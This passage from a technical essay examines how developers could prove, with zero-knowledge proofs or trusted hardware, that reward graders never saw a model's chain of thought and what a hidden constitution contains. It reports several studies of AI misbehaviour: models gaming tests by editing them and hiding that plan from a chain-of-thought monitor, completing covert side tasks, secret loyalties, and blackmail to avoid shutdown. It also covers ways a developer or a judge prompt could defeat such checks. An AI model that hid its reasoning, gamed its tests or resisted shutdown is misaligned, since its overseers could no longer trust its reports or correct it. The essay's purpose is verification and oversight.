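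Some methods for looking inside a model could run within a proof. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that stand out. On a model trained with the same 52 errors, several top tokens were forms of "AI", which fits the common theme of AI reward models. With Spanish text, the list included colours, and one of the five held-out errors was that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. The comparison needs only forward passes through two models, and zkLLMPoT already allows statements about a committed model and an earlier version of it, so a developer could reveal the list of tokens without showing the weights or the training data.

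Direct proof also doesn't show how durable a model's refusals are. Two models may refuse the same 1,000 requests, even though one would stop refusing after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and the other would keep refusing after thousands of steps. Evidence about training data can help, as the experiments on filtering biology data showed, but the auditor could also test durability directly. After the developer commits to the weights, the auditor would supply ten harmful examples and the training settings. The developer would prove that it correctly ran a short LoRA fine-tune on those examples, then prove how the altered model answers. Proving five passes through the ten examples would take about three and a half hours at VeriLoRA's slower speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, so an auditor would have time to try several attacks.

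## Proving that reward graders never read the chain of thought

A grader's score depends on both how it judges and what the developer gives it to read. Current language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that it may contain things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers. Developers therefore run monitors, programs that read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages. If a grader reads the reasoning too, the model can earn more reward by making its reasoning look innocent, which makes the monitors less useful.

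A developer might therefore promise that no grader read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their graders had received it by accident. Outsiders must rely on the companies' own accounts of how often this happened, so a proof would be useful.

### Rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning

The best evidence that this matters comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). OpenAI monitored a frontier model while training it on programming tasks. The model had to make a set of tests pass, and found two general ways to do so without solving the task. A monitor built on GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning.

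The researchers then used a monitor as a grader. They trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar tasks and let it edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. In the baseline run, the model earned its reward by passing the tests. In a second run, it also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

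Both models learned to cheat. The baseline model wrote its plans openly, and the monitor caught nearly all of its cheats. The other model cheated less and found more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the baseline model wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so, while the other model discussed a plausible bug at length and then changed a test so it always passed.

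Early in training, the model trained with pressure on its chain of thought solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues also simulated a service that rejects flagged answers and tries again, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted answers that involved cheating began to rise quickly for the model under pressure but stayed low for the baseline. They could detect this rise only because they had a separate test for cheating, which developers usually lack. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against strong pressure on the chain of thought and advises extreme caution even with light pressure.

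The experiment probably made hiding a cheat easier than it would be in practice. The monitor didn't see the model's actions, and editing a test takes little planning. A model may need to reason openly about a more complicated cheat, although Baker, Huizinga and colleagues expect more capable models to need this less.

### Anthropic's accidents

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are reward models trained on people's choices. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic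 gave no percentage for those models at the time.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One somewhat worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. More reassuringly, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so its wording probably did not carry hidden information, at least in mathematics.

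In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety research organisation Redwood Research criticised the company's procedures and counted this as at least the second independent accident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent it. Redwood Research praised Anthropic's openness and noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought. But it was concerned that a developer that can't reliably carry out its training plan can't rely on its safety measurements either.

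Redwood Research suggested two checks. Someone could read 100 random examples of the exact text the graders received. Or a program could alter the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leave everything else unchanged and test whether the reward changes. Redwood estimated that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most such errors before training.

Anthropic revised its figures in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that quotes the company's new report at length, gives the percentages in the table and describes them as lower bounds. The last column shows the probability that 100 random episodes include at least one with exposed reasoning.

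| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell from 8% to 5.1%, possibly because the new count includes only episodes that Anthropic trained on. The figure for Opus 4.6 weakens Redwood Research's claim that noticing the error in that model should have taken a few hours. At that rate, a check of 100 episodes would probably have missed it. A check that drew examples from every kind of task would have been more likely to find it, since the error affected only a few kinds.

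Anthropic also admitted that it had several times thought it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more. According to Mowshowitz, the company now thinks the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, a much firmer conclusion than it reached in April. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1%.

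### OpenAI's accident

Redwood Research criticized Anthropic for letting graders read the chain of thought and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that language-model graders had read the reasoning of several of its own recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

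OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, for two main reasons. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Second, a score for how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and the score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

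Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of episodes, and a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could easily go unnoticed. Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. 1% of 1.5% of that would still be 1.5 billion tokens, which is more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used.

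The review gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. That would be 15 episodes in a million across the run (the review says 150, apparently a slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that something like this had happened. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, and the main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

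OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. In all but one, it graded more samples than it had for any released model, and the properties it tracked did not change much. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that a rare habit, such as mentioning bad goals, might change much faster.

The reviewer also judged that the argument would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was choosing its evidence selectively. OpenAI left one important fact out of its post, the amount of computation it spends on reinforcement learning, because that figure is commercially sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this situation because a developer could prove that exposure stayed below 0.1% of episodes without revealing how many episodes there were.

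### Other ways that training can shape the reasoning

Even a perfect proof about graders wouldn't cover several other influences on the chain of thought. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this might happen, and Redwood Research now says researchers have observed it. The effect may be stronger in models that don't clearly separate reasoning from answers. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders are supposed to read it, and that this has shaped their reasoning more than the accidents did.

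A model can also inherit cautious-looking reasoning from fine-tuning on demonstrations, even if no grader reads its chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, which learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also selected some of these transcripts using filters that could read the chain of thought.

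Developers may also put pressure on the chain of thought without noticing. OpenAI used its monitor to find bugs in training tasks, then fixed them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out that this leaves the bugs that models exploit without saying so, and training could gradually reinforce that unstated cheating. A penalty for long reasoning could similarly push the model to do more of its thinking without writing it down.

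These indirect effects may still be small. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. But these findings are averages over the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tested, so the same objection about rare habits applies.

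#### Is all training on internal signals harmful?

A rule that graders may never see the reasoning could also be stricter than necessary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a related kind of training on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to avoid triggering probes, which are small classifiers that detect properties such as dishonesty from a model's internal activations. The models received no other training signal about safety.

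When the probe stayed fixed, the model soon learned to avoid it and kept the bad behaviour, much as OpenAI's model had learned to avoid the monitor. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the behaviour improved. One group of models complied with fewer harmful requests, and another model became more honest. After training, a new probe could detect the property about as well as before, so the training had not hidden it.

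This is good evidence against the view that any training on internal signals destroys them. It is much weaker evidence about the chain of thought, because the probes read activations rather than text, and a model can choose its words far more freely than it can rearrange its activations. The researchers checked that a probe could still find the property, but not whether a reader of the reasoning could. Some of the improvement was also odd, as when one model answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish".

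Even if a developer could safely put some pressure on the reasoning, the rule "no grader reads the reasoning" has a practical advantage over "graders apply only light pressure", because a program can check the first rule and nobody knows how much pressure the second should allow.

### How a developer could prove it

No published system appears to prove that graders never received the chain of thought. This section sketches how one could work, using the commitments and proofs from earlier sections. Nobody has built or tested this design.

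1. Before training, the developer commits to every grader and to the fixed text that surrounds the material it grades, such as its instructions and scoring rules.
2. During training, the developer splits each episode into segments and labels each one as prompt, reasoning, action, tool response or answer. The segments and their labels become the leaves of a Merkle tree.
3. For each grader call, the developer commits to the exact input and the resulting score, and records which segments went into the input.
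4. Afterwards, it proves that every input consists only of the fixed text and permitted segments.
5. It also proves that every reward used in training came from the scores in this log.

For a programming task, the segments might look like this:

| Segment | Label | May a grader receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request to repair a program | Prompt | Yes |
| 2. Plan to edit a test | Reasoning | No |
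| 3. Edited test file | Action | Yes |
| 4. Thoughts about how to describe the repair | Reasoning | No |
| 5. Message saying that the tests pass | Answer | Yes |

If T is the fixed text and x(j) is the text of segment j, the proof for each call checks that

```
input = T + x(j1) + x(j2) + … + x(jm)
label(j) ≠ reasoning   for every j used
```

where the plus signs mean joining the texts together. Here the grader could receive segments 1, 3 and 5. An error like Anthropic's would add segments 2 and 4, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for that call.

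The proof shows that the grader's input contains only fixed text and permitted segments, without searching it for reasoning. This also rules out a summary of the reasoning, which is neither. The developer has to commit to the fixed text before the episodes exist, because otherwise it could paste reasoning into the instructions.

Checking the inputs should be practical even for a large run, because it requires only hashing and comparing text. Running a 13-billion-parameter grader takes about 26 billion arithmetic operations per token, while hashing a token inside a proof takes roughly a thousand or fewer. The developer could therefore check every call rather than a sample. If it discovered a leak after training, it could still count the affected calls inside the proof and show that they made up less than a stated share of all calls.

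The fifth step is the hard one because it needs a training proof for reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of computation even for a small run.

#### Rerunning the graders

A developer could give the grader the whole transcript but log an input without the reasoning, perhaps because a bug adds the reasoning after the input is logged. The earlier spot check on a log of rewards would help here too. The auditor picks calls at random, and for each one the developer proves that the committed grader gives the recorded score on the recorded input.

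This proof would fail if the reasoning had changed the score, but it would succeed if the grader had read the reasoning and given the same score anyway. The test therefore checks whether the model received the rewards it would have received from graders that could not see its reasoning, which is slightly different from the original promise and arguably more important. It is a cryptographic version of Redwood Research's suggestion to alter the reasoning and see whether the reward changes.

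The developer has to fix the grader's random seed in advance. Many graders are language models that can score the same answer 6 out of 10 on one run and 7 on the next. If the developer could choose the seed afterwards, it could often find one that reproduced the recorded score. The graders must also run in arithmetic that the proof can repeat exactly.

The rarer the effect, the more grader calls the auditor needs to test. In Redwood Research's case for GPT-5.4 Thinking, access to the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the episodes. If each episode has one grader call, that is 0.015% of all scores, and the auditor would need about 20,000 random calls for a 95% chance of including at least one changed score. The earlier test of 10,000 answer pairs has the same number of passes, at an estimated cost of about $1,460 for a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumed 512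 tokens per pass, and transcripts of programming tasks are often much longer, so the real cost could be many times higher. The auditor could save effort by sampling more heavily from the end of training, where one of Anthropic's errors was concentrated.

### Where the proof could fail

The most serious weakness is that the developer could call a grader outside the log. This second grader could read the full transcript and add its score to the reward just before the weights change, and every logged call would still satisfy the rule. Only the fifth step can rule this out, by showing that the update used the logged rewards and no others.

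Training can also depend on the reasoning without any extra score. A developer could discard the episodes with suspicious reasoning and train on the rest, which would teach the model to avoid such reasoning roughly as well as a low reward would. To rule this out, the developer has to commit to every episode it generates and prove that it chose which ones to keep using a declared rule that doesn't depend on the reasoning. The same condition would have to cover the data for earlier fine-tuning, where Anthropic's filters had access to the chain of thought. It could not cover engineers who read the reasoning and then decide which bugs to fix.

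The developer could also label a segment of reasoning as an answer, and the proof would still be valid if a grader received it. Models usually write special markers where their reasoning begins and ends, so a public program inside the proof could assign the labels from these markers, which would prevent deliberate mislabelling. It wouldn't help when a model omits the closing marker or continues reasoning after it. Those cases would need a default, such as treating everything as reasoning until a closing marker appears.

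A model may also repeat its reasoning in a segment the grader is allowed to read. It might write a code comment saying that a function only appears to work, or explain its plan in the final message. If the grader lowers the score for this, the model may learn to stop writing such admissions anywhere, including in its chain of thought. A program could search the answer for long passages copied from the reasoning, but it would miss paraphrases. Banning all overlap would make no sense, because the reasoning is supposed to lead to the answer.

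The rule also has to define "reading". A script that penalises long reasoning by counting its tokens passes no text to a grader, but the reward still depends on the reasoning. Another script might receive the whole transcript, including the reasoning, but use only the last line to compute the reward. The strict version of the rule forbids both. A developer that needs a length penalty could declare an exception for the token count, and the proof would then show that nothing else about the reasoning affected the reward.

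### An exact rule about text, a statistical claim about behaviour

Once the segments have labels, checking the rule about graders requires no judgement from people or a classifier, unlike checking most predicates about a safety set's content. The program only checks whether any text labelled "reasoning" entered a grader's input. The result doesn't depend on what the text says, so the rule is hard to game through wording.

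Such a proof would be most useful against accidents like those of 2026. Neither company seems to have intended to train on the reasoning, which reached the graders through ordinary software errors in both cases. A developer that had to produce a valid proof for each batch of episodes would have found the error in the first batch, provided its log recorded the real inputs. Anthropic's leaks went unnoticed through several models. A developer could get most of this benefit by running the same check internally without cryptography, but the proof also gives outsiders a reason to believe the result.

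However, people want the developer to promise that the model's reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. That is a statistical claim about the finished model, so no rule about where text can go can establish it. An auditor could check it by adapting the direct test of a released model to use tasks that tempt the model to cheat, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. A program would detect the cheating, and the auditor would measure how much of it a monitor caught from the reasoning alone. If the model cheated 300 times and the monitor caught 285 of those cases, the monitor's detection rate for such tasks would be 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

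That test measures the combined effect of all the pressures, including demonstrations and the grading of answers, but only for the kinds of cheating the auditor thought to include. It would probably have missed the case that worried Redwood Research, a model that has stopped mentioning a rare bad goal. The proof about graders covers both rare and common goals because it doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, but it rules out only one reason a model might stop mentioning them.

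## Proving properties of an undisclosed constitution

The fixed instructions in a grader's input may include a constitution, which describes how the trained model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such documents, and both leave room for unpublished guidance. A developer could commit to the unpublished text and prove statements about it. No published system appears to do this, so the predicates in this section are a sketch that applies the methods from earlier sections.

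### What developers publish and what stays internal

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it the final authority on how Claude should behave. They say Anthropic may also write more specific guidelines, such as where to draw the line on medical advice or how to handle particular jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic may use some of these guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. They expect most guidelines to look mundane and say none should ever conflict with the constitution. Some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document.

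OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and updated it on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec does not describe the company's whole training process or every internal policy distinction.

When Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI wrote *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, these were the only two developers with a published specification. He notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the AI Office, so a regulator may be able to read one that the public can't.

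### How a constitution enters training

Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a principle from the constitution, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using a principle, and Anthropic used its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

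Anthropic's constitution for Claude used to be a list of separate principles. It is now a long essay with reasons for each rule. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including material that explains it, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers.

A developer can also train a model on documents about the constitution before any fine-tuning on demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), using synthetic documents that discuss a specification. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, these included internal memos, research reports and blog posts. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents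 discussed. A developer could therefore prove the same facts about both models' safety fine-tuning data, even though the models had learned different values.

### Checking the words

The easiest predicates concern the exact words of the hidden document. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its hidden document D contains the whole of a published text P, which is m characters long. It supplies the starting position i as a secret input, and the proof checks that

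```
D(i + j) = P(j)   for every j from 0 to m - 1
```

and that D matches the commitment. The constitution that Anthropic published has over 35,000 tokens, as Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, points out. By the earlier estimate for hashing inside a proof, hashing the whole document takes about 0.1% of the arithmetic that a 13-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token.

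This predicate is weaker than it looks, because the hidden document can also contain other text. A developer could add a final line, "None of this applies to requests from the company's owners", and the proof would still be valid. The proof should therefore also establish an upper bound on the length of the unpublished remainder. If there is no remainder, the developer doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, since it can open the commitment and let anyone compare the two texts.

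The auditor and developer also have to agree on which version and which parts of the published text they mean. OpenAI revises its Spec, and the *Model Spec* (2025) mixes instructions to the model with commentary for human readers, which a developer might reasonably leave out of training.

A second textual predicate is that a particular name does not appear. The proof compares the name with the text at every position. For a ten-letter name and a document of 140,000 characters, this takes at most 1.4 million letter comparisons, which is again very little computation. The auditor should choose the names after the developer has committed to the document, and can submit a long list of companies, politicians and executives.

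A search for names is easy to evade. The program can ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, but it will miss a nickname or a phrase such as "the firm that trained you". The search also raises false alarms, because a rule against favouring Anthropic has to mention Anthropic. The published constitution names the company throughout, so the search should cover only the unpublished remainder. If a developer proves that 499 names are absent but declines to do so for the 500th, the auditor can guess that the 500th is present.

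### Judging what a clause means

An auditor would rather know that no clause favours a particular party, whatever words it uses. No simple program can check this, so the proof would have to run a language model as a judge. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that no algorithm can define whether a general-purpose AI system's answer is correct or useful.

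The computation is affordable because there is only one document to read. At the speed that Xia and colleagues list for a 13-billion-parameter model, judging the constitution in 18 pieces of about 2,000 tokens would take four hours on one processor and cost about $8. But judging the pieces separately could miss a clause that favours someone only in combination with another clause. For example, one section could promise extra help to "priority partners" and another could define them 20 pages later. Reading the whole document at once would take more than a day even with a model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, by the earlier estimate for long texts.

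The judge's errors are a bigger problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three frontier models whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle.

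The result can therefore depend heavily on how the judges' votes are combined. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models were judged to have broken the Spec in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The judges assessed answers rather than clauses, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a model would detect favouritism in a constitution. The judges were also proprietary models, so an auditor would again have to use an open one.

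As with a public labelling model, a dishonest developer could reword a biased clause until the open judge passed it. It could also add a sentence, addressed to the judge, that describes the clause as standard and neutral. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the judge and its instructions only after the developer has committed to the document, though there are so few good open models that the developer could prepare for all of them.

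A different test would measure the document's effect without anyone having to interpret it. The auditor writes pairs of answers that are identical except for the party they concern, such as praise for the safety record of two invented products from different companies. The developer then proves what scores a committed grader gives both answers when its instructions include the hidden constitution. If the grader consistently scores one company's answers higher, the auditor can repeat the test without the constitution to see whether the document is responsible. This works like the earlier test of a committed reward model and has the same weakness, because the auditor has to think of testing the right company.

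### Why an auditor would look for favouritism

Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that trained the model. They mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

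Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty written into a model specification, but that a secret loyalty needs technical defences. A loyalty written into a hidden constitution is a mixture of the two, because it is stated in plain words that the public can't read. A proof about the document's meaning could expose it.

However, a developer that wanted a secret loyalty would have little reason to write it into a document it had committed to. Chan similarly argues that published specifications are unlikely to disclose objectionable behaviour of this kind. The developer, an intruder or a disloyal employee could instead teach the loyalty through training examples, even if the constitution were entirely fair. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to frontier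 companies by the time AI automates AI research.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) suggests looking at the training data. The researchers trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes, and a range of methods that study only a model's answers seldom found them, even when the auditors knew whom the model served. Monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned examples. It would not catch every loyalty, because the experiments with number sequences showed that a trait can also pass through data with no visible sign of it. But an auditor with a limited budget would probably learn more about loyalties from a classifier that reads the whole fine-tuning set than from one that reads the constitution.

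### Proving that the developer used the text

The developer can link a constitution to a grader using the log of grader inputs described in the previous section. The proof would need to check that every input contains the full committed constitution and, besides that, only declared instructions and the material to grade. Without the second check, the developer could add a line instructing the grader to ignore the constitution.

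This predicate would fail for a developer that follows the 2022 method, which uses one principle per comparison. The proof could instead accept any complete principle from the committed document and count how often each one appears. Requiring a minimum count for each principle would stop the developer from leaving out those it finds inconvenient.

Documents that discuss the constitution are harder to link to it, because they may never quote it. The developer would have to prove that the model writing them had the committed text in its instructions. This requires the same records as proofs about other model-written data.

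Even then, the constitution might not have affected the grader's scores. The auditor could check this by choosing random calls and asking the developer to prove the scores with and without the constitution. If the scores never changed, the constitution probably had little influence on the grading. But each proof with the constitution would cover more than 35,000 tokens. Even for a small grader, this would take over a day per call on one processor, and 1,000 calls would cost more than $48,000. The developer could probably avoid much of this expense by proving the computation for the constitution once and reusing that proof, since every input would begin with the same text.

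### Trusted hardware as a substitute

Specialised hardware can provide similar evidence with far less computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for developers who claim that their AI agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe requests and answers. The system is meant to show users that the public guardrail ran while keeping the agent secret.

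The system uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or change:

1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the isolated area, and the hardware records a hash of it.
2. The developer loads its private agent, which can communicate only through that program.
3. For each answer, the hardware platform signs a statement containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and answer.
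4. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one computed from the public code.

Jin and colleagues built this for agents running on Amazon's cloud. It made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. They report an average of 34%, though the simple mean of their four measurements is 30%. Producing the signed statement took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The computer they used cost $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent. The check detected all 210 simulated attacks, in which they altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer.

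They warn that users should not treat the result as proof of safety. Their harmful-content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find ways around it. The user also has to trust Amazon. In the experiments, the isolated program sent requests to Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the signed statement identified the program that sent them but not the model that answered.

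For a constitution, the roles would be reversed, with a public grading program and a secret document. The program would load the document, check it against the commitment, include it in every grader input and sign the scores. It could also run a large judge on the document at nearly normal speed. Chan suggests a related use, in which signed statements from hardware show that a company really uses the system prompt it published. Such statements are more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for proving how a developer used a constitution during a long training run, provided the auditor trusts the hardware maker. However, someone who extracted the hardware's signing key could forge any statement, a risk that zero-knowledge proofs avoid because they have no such key.

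### How closely models follow their documents

If an auditor knows what a constitution contains and that the developer used it, how much they can infer about the model depends on how closely models follow such documents.

Models follow their constitutions fairly well on simple requests. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important points such as avoiding political manipulation.

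OpenAI's own figures are similar. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score, was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are everyday requests without tricks and the scores don't reflect how serious each violation is.

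Adherence is much worse when principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve frontier models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Spec. All five complied on 76.1% of random requests from this collection, but on only 17.9% of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. The share where all five failed rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. They traced such failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Spec. These requests are much harder than ordinary ones, so the percentages don't describe typical behaviour. But they show that even a reader with the full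 text can't always predict what a model will do, and an auditor with a few proven facts about the text would do worse.

According to OpenAI, the gap can also arise because training lags behind revisions of the Spec or accidentally teaches something that contradicts it, or because a model gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

Training on documents about a constitution may narrow the gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's earlier finding that models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on very similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment. According to the paper, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems did improve alignment, although they looked nothing like the tests.

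It is less clear how long such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. The effects can survive later reinforcement learning, but they are sensitive to training settings and to cues in the prompt. Models can also learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, which is a concern for a constitution whose most important rules begin with "never".

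### Would publishing the text be better?

Publishing a constitution is clearly better than proving anything about its content. Thousands of people can then read each clause, so nobody has to rely on a judge model that agrees with other judge models 70% of the time. Outside researchers could look for contradictions in the Model Spec only because OpenAI had published it. Anthropic adds that publication lets people tell which of its models' behaviours it intended.

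An undisclosed constitution may not stay secret. Before Anthropic published its constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that it had memorized during training. Willison reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document.

The case for hiding the internal guidelines is stronger, since some of them deal with known jailbreaks. The most useful statement to prove about them is Anthropic's existing claim that no guideline conflicts with the constitution. Checking this requires judgement about meaning, which a person could supply. A document of 35,000 tokens takes about two hours to read, so the developer could open its commitment to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Their verdict would be more trustworthy than that of a small model inside a proof, and the commitment would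 stop the developer from showing them one text and using another.

Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules also limits what a program can check. Askell and colleagues concede that this approach gives up some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation to handle unforeseen situations better. If regulators rewarded developers for proving predicates, developers might switch to simple rules that make proofs easy but produce worse models. Chan is similarly concerned that pressure to show adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out the difficult parts.

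Publishing a constitution does not show that the developer used it, or that it used no other text. One comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that publishing the full specification is of little use unless the company promises to keep doing so, since it could otherwise switch to a secret one the following year. The comment also asks for the specifications of models that a company uses only internally, for example to automate its research or lobbying. A developer could meet both demands by publishing the constitution, committing to the guidelines, and proving for each new model, including internal ones, that its graders and data-writing models received no instructions other than those texts.
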